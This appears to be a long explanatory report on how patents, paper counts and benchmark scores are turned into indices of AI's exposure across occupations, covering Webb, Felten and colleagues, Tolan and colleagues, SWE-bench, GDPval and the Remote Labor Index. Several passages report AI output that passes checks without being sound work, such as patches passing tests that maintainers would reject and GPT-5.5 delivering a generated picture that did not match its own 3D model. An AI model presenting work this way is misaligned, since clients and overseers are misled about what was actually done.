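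Government policy can have a similar effect. Critics of China's patent boom argue that subsidies and official targets have encouraged firms and universities to file inventions of little value. In 2023 China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States 48,197, according to Fang and colleagues. AI patents made up 20.5% of all patents in China and 21.2% in the United States, so China's lead in AI patents mostly reflects its much larger number of patents overall.

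Government support for patents can distort a ranking of occupations when it favours particular fields. A subsidy for all patents alike might leave the order unchanged, as equal patenting rates do in the table of writing and inspection. China's patents on computer vision have surged since 2022, and Fang and colleagues suggest that targeted policy support may be one cause, along with investment and industrial demand. In an index that included those patents, inspectors and security guards could rise in the ranking because of a change in industrial policy.

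Subsidies distort the results more when researchers treat the number of patents as a measure of ability. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), a study of job advertisements and Chinese listed companies, measures a firm's "AI capability" by its stock of AI patents. The paper defends patents as a more direct and stable measure than job advertisements or surveys, and they may well be more stable. Each year's stock is the previous year's, reduced by a fixed rate of depreciation, plus the number of new applications. A company that files ten applications to meet an official target therefore gains as much "capability" as one that files ten on systems its customers use every day. The applications count as soon as they are filed, before any examiner has looked at them.

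### Experiments that nobody ran

US law lets inventors patent an invention without building it. They may also describe experiments they have not carried out and the results they expect, which lawyers call prophetic examples. Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, quotes one from a patent on a plant extract, in which a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer takes the extract for three years and his tumour shrinks. There was no such patient, and real experiments have found that the compound is extremely toxic.

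Freilich could count these examples because the US patent office requires applicants to describe imagined, or "prophetic", experiments in the present or future tense and to use the past tense only for real ones. She searched about 2.2 million patents and applications in chemistry and biology, which contained 12.3 million examples. At least 17% of the examples were prophetic, and at least 24% of the patents with examples included a prophetic one.

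Freilich checked scientific articles that cited prophetic examples and found that 99% cited them as though somebody had done the work. A program that compares patents with job tasks is unlikely to distinguish hypothetical work from completed work either. Webb's program would take the same word pair from "method for treating cancer" whether or not the inventor had treated anyone.

Freilich's percentages should not be applied to AI patents. She chose chemistry and biology because patents in those fields commonly contain experimental data, and she did not study software. But the legal doctrine that lets an inventor patent something without having made it also applies outside chemistry. In a field where patents seldom report experiments, the more likely problem is that they give no results, real or imagined. A patent can describe in detail a system for summarising medical records without stating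 how often the summaries are wrong.

Inventors also tend to file early in a research project, as Griliches noted, when most of the development work is still to come. Early filings could help forecasters learn of a technology before the product exists, but many of them describe projects whose outcome nobody yet knew.

### What counts as an AI patent

To build an index of AI patents, someone first has to decide which patents are about AI. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) applied four existing methods for doing this to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

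| Method | What makes a patent count as AI | Patents found | Growth in the 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Terms for neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,145 | Faster than in the 2000s |
| Science | Citations of scientific research on AI | 178,004 | Slower |
| WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency) | Keywords combined with official technology codes | 158,652 | Faster |
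| USPTO (the US patent office) | A program trained on patent texts and citations | 595,047 | Slower |

About 732,000 patents were classified as AI by at least one of four methods, and 10,062 of them, or about 1.4%, were classified as AI by all four. AI's share of new US patents in 2019 ranged from 3% to 17%, depending on the method.

The 1.4% figure slightly overstates the disagreement. The keyword method found only 54,145 patents, about 7% of the total, so the four methods could not have agreed on more than that. Still, fewer than one in five of those patents appear in all three other sets. When Hötte and colleagues compared the methods two at a time, the patents found by both made up at most about a fifth of those found by either.

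The choice of method matters little to someone who wants to know whether AI patenting has grown or who does most of it. All four sets show few AI patents in the 1990s and many more later, and all put IBM, Microsoft and Google among the leading owners.

A ranking of occupations is more sensitive to the choice of patent set, because the sets contain different kinds of invention. The official heading "performing operations", which covers much of the machinery used in factories and transport, accounts for 31% of the keyword set but only 4% of the USPTO set. Chemistry accounts for 16% of the science set and 1% of the WIPO set. An index built from the keyword set would probably rank machine operators higher, and one built from the science set would rank laboratory staff higher, even if the two indices were otherwise identical. Webb also selects patents by keyword, searching for phrases such as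 "neural network", so his ranking depends on how the patents were chosen.

Assigning patents to fields of work can introduce errors. Griliches describes an official attempt in the 1970s to link patent categories with industries, which placed engine patents under both cars and aircraft. Japanese companies were patenting a great many car engines, so Japan seemed to have a fast-growing number of aircraft inventions when its aircraft industry was rudimentary. The match between radiotherapy planning and mental health counselling in AI Impact was a similar mistake.

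### Better classification and market value

Fang and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They built a new classifier from PatentSBERTa, a language model trained on patent text, using patents that people had labelled as AI or not. They set aside a fifth of the labelled patents for testing.

The new classifier found 91.3% of the real AI patents (its recall), and 97.0% of the patents it flagged were really about AI (its precision). Fang and colleagues give a recall of 37.5% and a precision of 40.5% for the patent office's own program, which means it missed more than half of the real AI patents and more than half of those it flagged were about something else.

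This large improvement suggests that some of the disagreement among the four methods came from mistakes by the USPTO program rather than from different ideas of what AI is. But one program's mistakes can't explain why the other three methods agree so little with one another. The new classifier also learned from labels produced for the patent office's dataset, so its high scores show that it applies those labels consistently, but not whether the labels define AI correctly.

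Fang and colleagues therefore made further checks that did not rely on the labels. They compared patents that only their program had flagged as AI with patents that only the USPTO's program had flagged. The patents flagged by their program were more closely linked by citations to the patents that both programs had flagged. They were also closer to those patents in wording, in every subfield except natural language processing. That exception is a drawback for anyone using the patents to study language models, but overall the checks support the new program.

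They then estimated each patent's value from the unusual movement in the owner's share price around the day of the grant, using a method that Kogan and colleagues developed in 2017. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries and in every subfield they examined. In the United States, the difference was especially large for machine learning, planning and natural language processing.

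This is good evidence against the claim that China's AI patents exist only to collect subsidies, since investors would have little reason to bid up a company's shares over a worthless document. But the estimates cover only companies listed on a stock exchange, and universities and state-owned enterprises hold many of China's AI patents, so Fang and colleagues also looked at citations. Slightly more than half of private Chinese firms' measured tendency to cite earlier AI patents went to patents from state-owned enterprises and research institutions, and the rest went to patents from other private firms. At least some of the patents that the estimates leave out therefore seem to be useful to other inventors.

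An index could use both advances by starting from a cleaner set of patents and giving more weight to the valuable ones. This would reduce the influence of patents filed only as bargaining chips or to meet a target. The index would still miss inventions that companies keep secret, so it could put two fields in the wrong order.

The remaining patents would still not be tests of what AI can do. The share-price method estimates how much money investors expect one owner to make from a patent, which depends on the owner as well as the invention. Fang and colleagues attribute the higher average value of US patents to differences in market size and capitalisation. The same program could be worth far more to a company with a million customers than to one with a thousand, even though it would be equally accurate for both.

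A company could patent software that drafts referral letters from a doctor's notes before anyone had checked the letters it writes. An examiner would consider whether the idea was new and potentially useful, a standard that Griliches says "is not very high". The classifier could correctly label the patent as AI, and the company's shares could rise on the day of the grant, with the letters still unchecked.

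## How are research papers and lists of benchmarks turned into indices?

Unlike a patent, a benchmark includes a test. If a developer reports that a system transcribed 95% of the words in a set of recorded phone calls, somebody has compared its transcripts with the right answers. An index built from benchmarks could therefore start from what AI systems have done, rather than what inventors hope they will do. In practice, some researchers use the scores, others count how much people write about each benchmark, and one of the best-known indices uses neither.

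### Counting documents about each benchmark

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) scored 119 occupations using 328 benchmarks. Most benchmarks, such as Atari games, don't resemble anything people do at work, so the researchers connected benchmarks to jobs through 14 cognitive abilities. These include visual processing, planning, and "comprehension and expression", which covers understanding and producing language.

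Six annotators marked which of 14 abilities each of 59 work tasks absolutely requires. An ability counted if at least two of them marked it. All six agreed that writing letters, memos or emails requires comprehension and expression, and none thought that standing requires any of the abilities. A group of AI researchers linked the benchmarks to the same abilities.

The team then measured activity by searching AI Topics, an archive kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The archive includes news stories and blog posts as well as research papers. A benchmark's activity is its share of the hits in a year, averaged over a chosen period. Adding up the benchmarks linked to an ability gives that ability's share of all AI activity. An occupation's score is then:

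score = Σ (w × a)

The sum runs over the 14 abilities. For each one, w is its share of what the occupation requires and a is its share of AI activity. The values of w add up to 1, so each ability counts for less in an occupation that requires many. Tolan and colleagues compare a surgeon with a person who screens offensive images online. Both rely on vision, but the surgeon also needs skilled hands, so research on vision adds less to the surgeon's score.

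Office clerks, doctors and teachers scored as more exposed than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants. Most of the exposure came through abilities that deal with ideas, including comprehension, searching for relevant information, and forming concepts.

The researchers counted documents instead of using benchmark scores because scores from different fields are hard to compare. One benchmark measures the percentage of objects a system identifies correctly, another the points it wins in a game, and progress on either can come in sudden jumps. Documents can be counted the same way whether they are about translation or chess.

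### When a falling count means success

The drawback is that a count of documents measures effort and attention. Tolan and colleagues say plainly that activity "is not an indication of progress", and that people pay less attention both to problems AI has solved and to problems that are still far too hard for it. An invented benchmark shows what this does to a forecast:

| Year | Errors by the best system | Documents about the benchmark |
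|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20 |
| 5 | 30% | 200 |
| 10 | 2% | 20 |

A forecaster who saw only the last column would conclude that AI was no more capable in year 10 than in year 1, and that it was most capable in year 5, when the best system still got almost a third of the answers wrong.

Real benchmarks go through similar cycles. Researchers moved from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, to the harder CIFAR-100, and from one version of the reading test SQuAD to a more difficult one. A fall in documents about the old test could simply mean that it had become too easy for current systems. Grouping benchmarks by the ability they test helps, because documents about the new test can offset the fall if that test is on the list.

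The board game Go is a more striking case. Its share of hits was roughly flat from 2009 to 2018, the decade in which programs overtook the best human players. Its share was also nearly six times that of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that helped start the deep learning boom, perhaps partly because "go" is a common English verb.

The trend for language was misleading too. The share of activity linked to comprehension and expression declined slightly between 2008 and 2018, although the number of documents grew because AI research as a whole was growing quickly. Language models made their breakthrough around 2020, when anyone extending that trend would have expected language to matter less. The index did better because it used the level of activity in 2018, when language was still among the busiest areas.

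A low count can also mean that nobody has devised a test. The researchers found almost no activity on social interaction, and suggested that this might be partly because suitable benchmarks are lacking and partly because the problem is hard. If the problem is hard, progress may be slow, but if only the tests are missing, AI could improve a great deal without affecting the index.

Tolan and colleagues accept that research effort is not necessarily a good guide to future progress, because some active fields turn out to be dead ends. Yet to link research activity to jobs, they assume that high activity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress that people can soon put to use. They give two examples, translation and object recognition, where intense research came with undeniable progress, but the assumption needs to hold for all 328 benchmarks.

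They also compared their activity measure with Google searches for the same benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 after leaving out benchmarks that hardly anyone searched for. This supports using the measure to track interest in benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the measure tracks progress on them, because people search for unsolved problems as well as solved ones.

### What laboratories no longer publish

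Any count of papers also depends on what AI companies choose to disclose. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's scores on many tests but left out its size, training data and training method. A company can therefore release a major advance while publishing little of the research behind it, though one report doesn't show how much the leading laboratories publish overall.

Secrecy would affect some counts more than others. If a laboratory releases a strong model without a paper, a count of scientific papers would not include the work. The archive that Tolan's team searched might still include it, because journalists and bloggers would write about the model and might name the benchmarks it did well on. But a count from the archive would depend on press coverage, which is greater for famous companies.

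### Can AI systems forecast the next papers?

If papers are an early sign of new capabilities, it would help to know which papers are coming. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict this from the existing literature. The study used about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, with the second year as the period to forecast.

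In one test, a model received the titles and abstracts of the papers that had most influenced a later paper. It had to write the later paper's title and abstract. A language model graded the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real title and abstract.

| Text compared with the real later paper | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, unchanged | 4.31 |
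| GPT-5's forecast | 5.64 |
| Forecast by a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

The best forecast scored only about one and a half points higher than returning one of the papers the model had started from. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because a real forecaster wouldn't know which earlier papers a future paper would build on. When systems had to guess these from the authors' names and the earlier literature, only about 7% of the best system's top choices were right. Newer models may do better, but these results are far from a useful forecast.

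Ajith and colleagues also tried to forecast how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change from the first year to the second. This is closer to what an index needs, since an index can use the number of papers on each topic without their content. The best method had an R² of 0.17. It relied on how much authors already working on a topic had published and how often others had cited them.

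Another method, based on citations, had a correlation of 0.61 with the real changes but an R² of −2.37. It was fairly good at predicting which topics would gain, but its estimates of the amounts were far off. R² can be negative when forecasts are not refitted to the results, and a negative value means that someone who knew the true average change in advance and guessed it for every topic would have been more accurate. All the methods in this test were simple, so 0.17 is a starting point and not an upper limit.

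Finally, the researchers had the systems generate a year of AI research, starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024. For each new paper, a program chose a team of authors and earlier papers to build on, and GPT-5 wrote a title and abstract. These synthetic papers joined the literature, so later ones could build on them.

The synthetic papers were less diverse than real papers from the same months. They also became less novel over the year when compared with everything written up to that point, including other synthetic papers. Most of that decline disappeared when the researchers compared them only with the real literature from before October 2024, so the models were increasingly repeating one another rather than drifting back towards old research.

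The program chose teams and earlier papers that were more varied than in real life, which suggests that the sameness came from GPT-5's writing. A forecaster who used synthetic papers to predict research directions would probably expect too few new ones. That matters especially for AI forecasts, because one unexpected direction can change what the systems can do.

### Using the scores: the 2018 index

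*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) used benchmark results themselves to examine which occupations had been most affected by advances in AI between 2010 and 2015. The results came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that was tracking AI's performance on many tests.

They first put the different tests on a common scale using logarithms of the error rate. On such a scale, cutting errors from 20% to 10% counts as much as cutting them from 10% to 5%. They then calculated an average rate of progress for each kind of AI application. A draft of the paper, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2017), lists the rates for 16 applications, including these:

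| Application | Measured progress |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.271 |
| Image recognition | 0.230 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.189 |
| Speech recognition | 0.081 |
| Language modelling | 0.013 |
| Translation | 0.009 |
| Conversation | 0 |
| Writing computer programs | 0 |

Seven of the 16 applications got a zero because the EFF had little or no data on their past progress, so the index counted missing data as a lack of progress. Two of the seven, conversation and programming, are now among the main uses of AI.

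Progress in video games counted about 21 times as much as progress in language modelling, which helps explain the draft's ranking of occupations. Airline pilots came first, followed by physicists and surgeons. Telemarketers, whose work consists of talking to people, came second from the bottom. When the researchers simulated progress in one application at a time, telemarketers ranked last for video games and image recognition but were not among the bottom ten for speech recognition.

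As a check, the draft compared the scores with a list of occupations whose official descriptions the US government planned to update. Heavily affected occupations were slightly more likely to be on the list. The correlation was 0.07, so the scores explained only about 0.5% of the variation in which occupations were listed.

### Dropping the scores: the 2021 index

The better-known version is the AI Occupational Exposure index, which Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) introduced in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. It concerns the future rather than the past and covers ten applications: strategy games, video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition, and recognising instrumental music.

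O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, ranging from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. For every pairing of an application with an ability, the index has a rating x between 0 and 1. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A:

A = Σ x

An ability with a rating of 0.5 for all ten applications would have an exposure of 5. The occupation's score is the weighted average of these exposures:

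score = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

Both sums run over the 52 abilities. L is the level of the ability that the occupation needs, and I is the ability's importance. Both come from O\*NET, and each is divided by the maximum of its scale. The denominator corrects for the breadth of abilities an occupation uses. Without it, surgeons and physicists had almost the same score, partly because surgeons use so many different abilities.

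The ratings came from gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022), an OECD study that used the ratings from a 2019 version of the index, about 200 people per application said whether it could be used for a given ability, and the rating is the share who said yes. A rating of 0.5 means that half the respondents thought, for example, that speech recognition could be used for oral comprehension, not that AI has half of a person's ability. If everyone agreed that an application could help a little, the rating would be 1.

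The formula has no term for progress. Felten and colleagues say they weight all ten applications equally, and *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) confirms that every weight was 1. The 2021 index is therefore built from judgements about named applications and contains no benchmark scores. Benchmarks influenced it only through the choice of applications, which were those with recorded progress since 2010. Every score would be the same if translation systems had stopped improving in 2011 or become perfect by 2020.

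The researchers weighted the applications equally because they wanted to estimate which jobs the applications might affect in future, and past progress needn't be a good guide to that. Equal weights also spared them an arbitrary decision about which applications matter most. But equal weighting is itself a decision to count an advance in recognising instrumental music as much as one in language modelling, which few people would do if they had to set the weights today.

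### Following the scores year by year

*AI Unboxed and Jobs* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2024) reintroduced the benchmark results. Its dynamic index has a value for each occupation in each year from 2010 to 2023. It covers nine of the ten applications in the 2021 index, leaving out instrumental music for lack of data.

They took results from the EFF and from Papers With Code, an online collection of machine-learning results. For each benchmark, they tracked the best performance to date and converted it to a logarithmic scale, as in the 2018 index. If the best error rate halves in a year, the converted value rises by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. An application's progress in a year is the average rise across its benchmarks.

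Suppose the error rate on the only speech recognition benchmark halves in a year, which counts as progress of about 0.7. The table shows how this progress would apply to a medical secretary, using invented ratings and only three abilities.

| Ability | Rating for speech recognition | Progress × rating | Share of the secretary's job | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comprehension | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.168 |
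| Written expression | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| Manual dexterity | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The secretary's exposure rises by 0.168 + 0.105 = 0.273. For a roofer whose job is 10% oral comprehension, 10% written expression and 80% manual dexterity, the rise would be 0.077. The full index uses the same calculation with 52 abilities and adds up the results for all nine applications.

The 2021 formula would give the secretary 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.39 for speech recognition, however far the error rate fell. The dynamic index does respond to the error rate, but the ratings still determine which occupations benefit. The calculation does not account for whether the system can spell drug names.

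Engberg and colleagues then reduce the scores of occupations that require social skills, by up to 31% for the most social ones, such as clergy and chief executives. They assume that AI will find it harder to replace social work because many people will still want a human for spiritual guidance or leadership. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The assumption also affects the result. Among occupations with similar cognitive and physical demands, more social ones score lower on the dynamic index but higher on the 2021 index.

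The last step is to add up the yearly changes since 2010. The total measures accumulated improvement and does not show whether AI has reached a particular standard. Cutting errors from 50% to 25% adds as much as cutting them from 2% to 1%, although a clinic might find only the second system useful. The total also stops rising if researchers stop reporting results on a benchmark, just as it would if AI stopped improving.

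By 2023, proofreaders were the most exposed occupation and dancers the least. The researchers also calculated an index for each application. Telemarketers rank first for speech recognition, which makes sense. Poets, lyricists and creative writers rank first for image generation, ahead of graphic designers, presumably because poets need abilities, such as originality, that the ratings connect with making pictures. An index based on general abilities can't account for the fact that an image generator can't write a poem.

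### How much the benchmark scores affect the ranking

Measured progress makes little difference to the overall order of occupations. Engberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between the 2018 index, which uses benchmark scores, and the 2021 index, which doesn't. In 2023, Felten and colleagues set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero, and the new scores still had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones.

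Changing the weights hardly affects the ranking, which means that the ranking contains little information about AI. The ratings connect nearly every application with cognitive abilities and few with physical ones, so any mixture of applications puts office jobs near the top and manual jobs near the bottom. Engberg and colleagues found that an occupation's social, cognitive and physical demands alone explained 93% of the variation in both the 2018 and 2021 indices and 85% in their own index, but only 15% in Webb's patent index.

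The choice of applications matters more for individual occupations. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries lead the 2021 ranking, and telemarketers are not in its top 20. Telemarketers come first in the version that counts only language modelling, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history.

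## Does a benchmark's description tell us what an AI system can do at work?

People who link benchmarks to jobs usually rely on each benchmark's name and a short description. To draw conclusions about work from these, they have to assume that the benchmark's problems test the ability it is named after, and that a system with this ability could do jobs that require it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a popular benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, and an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the stored one. A reader might infer from a high score that a system could do a bookkeeper's work.

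The score is evidence of how well a system solves word problems. How strongly it supports claims about reasoning depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Even if that validity is high, the score might not be good evidence of bookkeeping ability, because a bookkeeper also has to chase missing receipts and notice when an invoice looks wrong.

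### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench is a good case because its problems come from real work. *SWE-bench* (2023) describes 2,294 software engineering problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem began as an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. The AI system receives the project's code and the issue's text, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of the problems. The paper presents advances on the benchmark as steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous".

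Many later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people checked for unfair tests. A program applies the system's changes to the code and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should pass if the changes resolve the issue. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass if the changes haven't broken anything those tests cover. The tests don't check whether the new code is easy for other programmers to read or follows the project's conventions.

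The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. That leaves little room to improve on Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%, which Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 455*.

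The evaluation group METR (2026) examined whether code that passes the tests would satisfy the software's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of changes) by five AI models, and 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

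Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of these patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the software or did not resolve the issue.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. METR also found that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available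 at their release.

The automatic score and the maintainers' verdict are based on different standards, so both can be correct. It would be a mistake to read "solves 60% of real issues" as meaning that maintainers would accept the system's solutions to 60% of issues. It would be a bigger mistake to read it as 60% of a software developer's job, because the human solutions in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines of code on average, and somebody had already decided what needed changing.

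### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language-model benchmarks give good reasons to believe that a benchmark measures what they claim it does. They began with 46,114 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that did not fit, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read the papers in their own fields, kept 445, and answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark.

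| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
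| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. That is a problem for any index that relies on descriptions. Two benchmarks described as tests of "reasoning" may contain quite different problems, yet a program that compares wording would link both to the same jobs.

The choice of problems can also make a benchmark a poor guide to work that seems very similar. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A reader couldn't learn this from a description such as "competition mathematics".

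The percentages are approximate. In a sample of 46 papers read by two reviewers, the average kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences, and some of those are now among the most influential.

A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, although they think its scores are probably inflated by contamination, which happens when a model's training text includes the test questions or close variants of them. Models did significantly worse on new questions that other researchers wrote in the same style. The review is therefore better evidence that readers often have no good reason to trust a benchmark's description than that most descriptions are false.

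### How fast a description goes out of date

Even an accurate description may not stay useful for long. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper and reported that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools while answering. An index that compared the paper's description of the benchmark with job tasks would have given the same result in both months.

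Tools probably explain only a small part of the increase. Among the models compared in OpenAI's 2026 product announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score on the exam is 65.0% with tools and 59.1% without.

The starting score was low partly because Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so 8% understated how much academic knowledge those models had. Contamination may have raised later models' scores. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-open mathematical problems, whose answers no model could have memorised.

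The rise therefore shows a large, real improvement in answering difficult questions that have a known and checkable answer. Experts answer some questions like these at work, but they spend much of their time on other things. A doctor has to find out what is wrong with a patient who describes the symptoms badly, and an engineer may discover that the bridge a client asked for won't meet the client's needs. Phan and colleagues cautioned that a high score would not, on its own, show that AI could do research independently.

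Descriptions of how well AI performs on a benchmark go out of date even faster than descriptions of its questions. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, which describes a benchmark of freelance projects, puts current scores "in the low single-digit percentages", but the best published score is now about 16%. The summary of SWE-bench still describes the best models as resolving "only the simplest issues". Anyone who built an index from such texts in late 2026 would mix evidence from different periods, often without dates to tell them apart.

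### Testing AI on paid work

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by giving AI systems tasks from people's jobs and asking professionals to judge the results. Two benchmarks published in autumn 2025 do this.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer. In another, a government employee answers an email about a savings plan.

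The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam, created the Remote Labor Index. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, together with the original instructions and files. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

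| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the benchmark | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts, who choose between the AI's work and a professional's or call a tie | Trained evaluators and experts, who decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's |
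| Best score at launch | 47% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score by July 2026 | No comparable figure | 15.8% |

The GDPval scores are the share of tasks on which the AI's work won or tied. The launch result, reported by the news site CoinGeek, was Claude Opus 4.1's. The February figures come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and the 74% was GPT-5.2 Pro's score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the 15.8% as Claude Fable 5's score, while Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) gives 16.1%.

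In February 2026, a forecaster could have concluded from GDPval that AI was nearly as good as professionals, or from the Remote Labor Index that it could do hardly any paid work. The benchmarks' descriptions would not have helped explain the difference. GDPval's title includes the phrase "real-world economically valuable tasks", and the summary of the Remote Labor Index includes "real-world, economically valuable projects". A program that compares wording would treat these phrases as almost the same.

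Brand and Burnham offer two explanations for the gap. The freelance projects take people longer, and AI models are generally worse with images, sound and video than with text. The second explanation looks stronger, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on the Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Some digital art or coding projects that would take a person hours took models minutes, but models failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

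Scores also depend on the time and tools that models are given. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. For the 15.8% result, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts and sent them back for revision. Some of the increase since launch therefore comes from more time and better tools, but not all of it can, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had greatly improved the software and time limits.

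The judges are less likely to explain the gap, since both benchmarks have people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and both count a tie as a success. Using an AI judge instead can change the results a great deal. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%.

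For example, a client in one of GPT-5.5's projects wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator and did not show the crude 3D model GPT-5.5 had built. To notice the mismatch, a judge would have to open the 3D file in the right program and look around the model, which current AI systems often can't do reliably.

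The AI judge did rank the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It would have been useful for finding the best model, but badly misleading about how much work that model could do. The same caution applies to newer GDPval results. According to Brand and Burnham, the company Artificial Analysis runs the public GDPval tasks with an AI judge that compares models only with one another. Its scores can show that a new model is better than an old one, but not how often either matches a professional.

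Both benchmarks are much closer to work than an exam is, but neither is a representative sample of an occupation. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for freelancers. It leaves out projects that require talking to people and projects whose results evaluators could not easily inspect, such as back-end programming. GDPval's instructions and files contain everything the worker needs to be told. Neither benchmark tests tasks like a medical secretary asking a doctor what an unclear note means. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, mainly as assistants to which people can delegate separate tasks.

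### Inventing a training method

People might also expect AI to do AI research well, judging by its coding scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models can carry out a whole research project, from having an idea to showing that it works. The task was to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training.

For comparison, Epoch chose a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but had no internet access.

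On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that the human method produced, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

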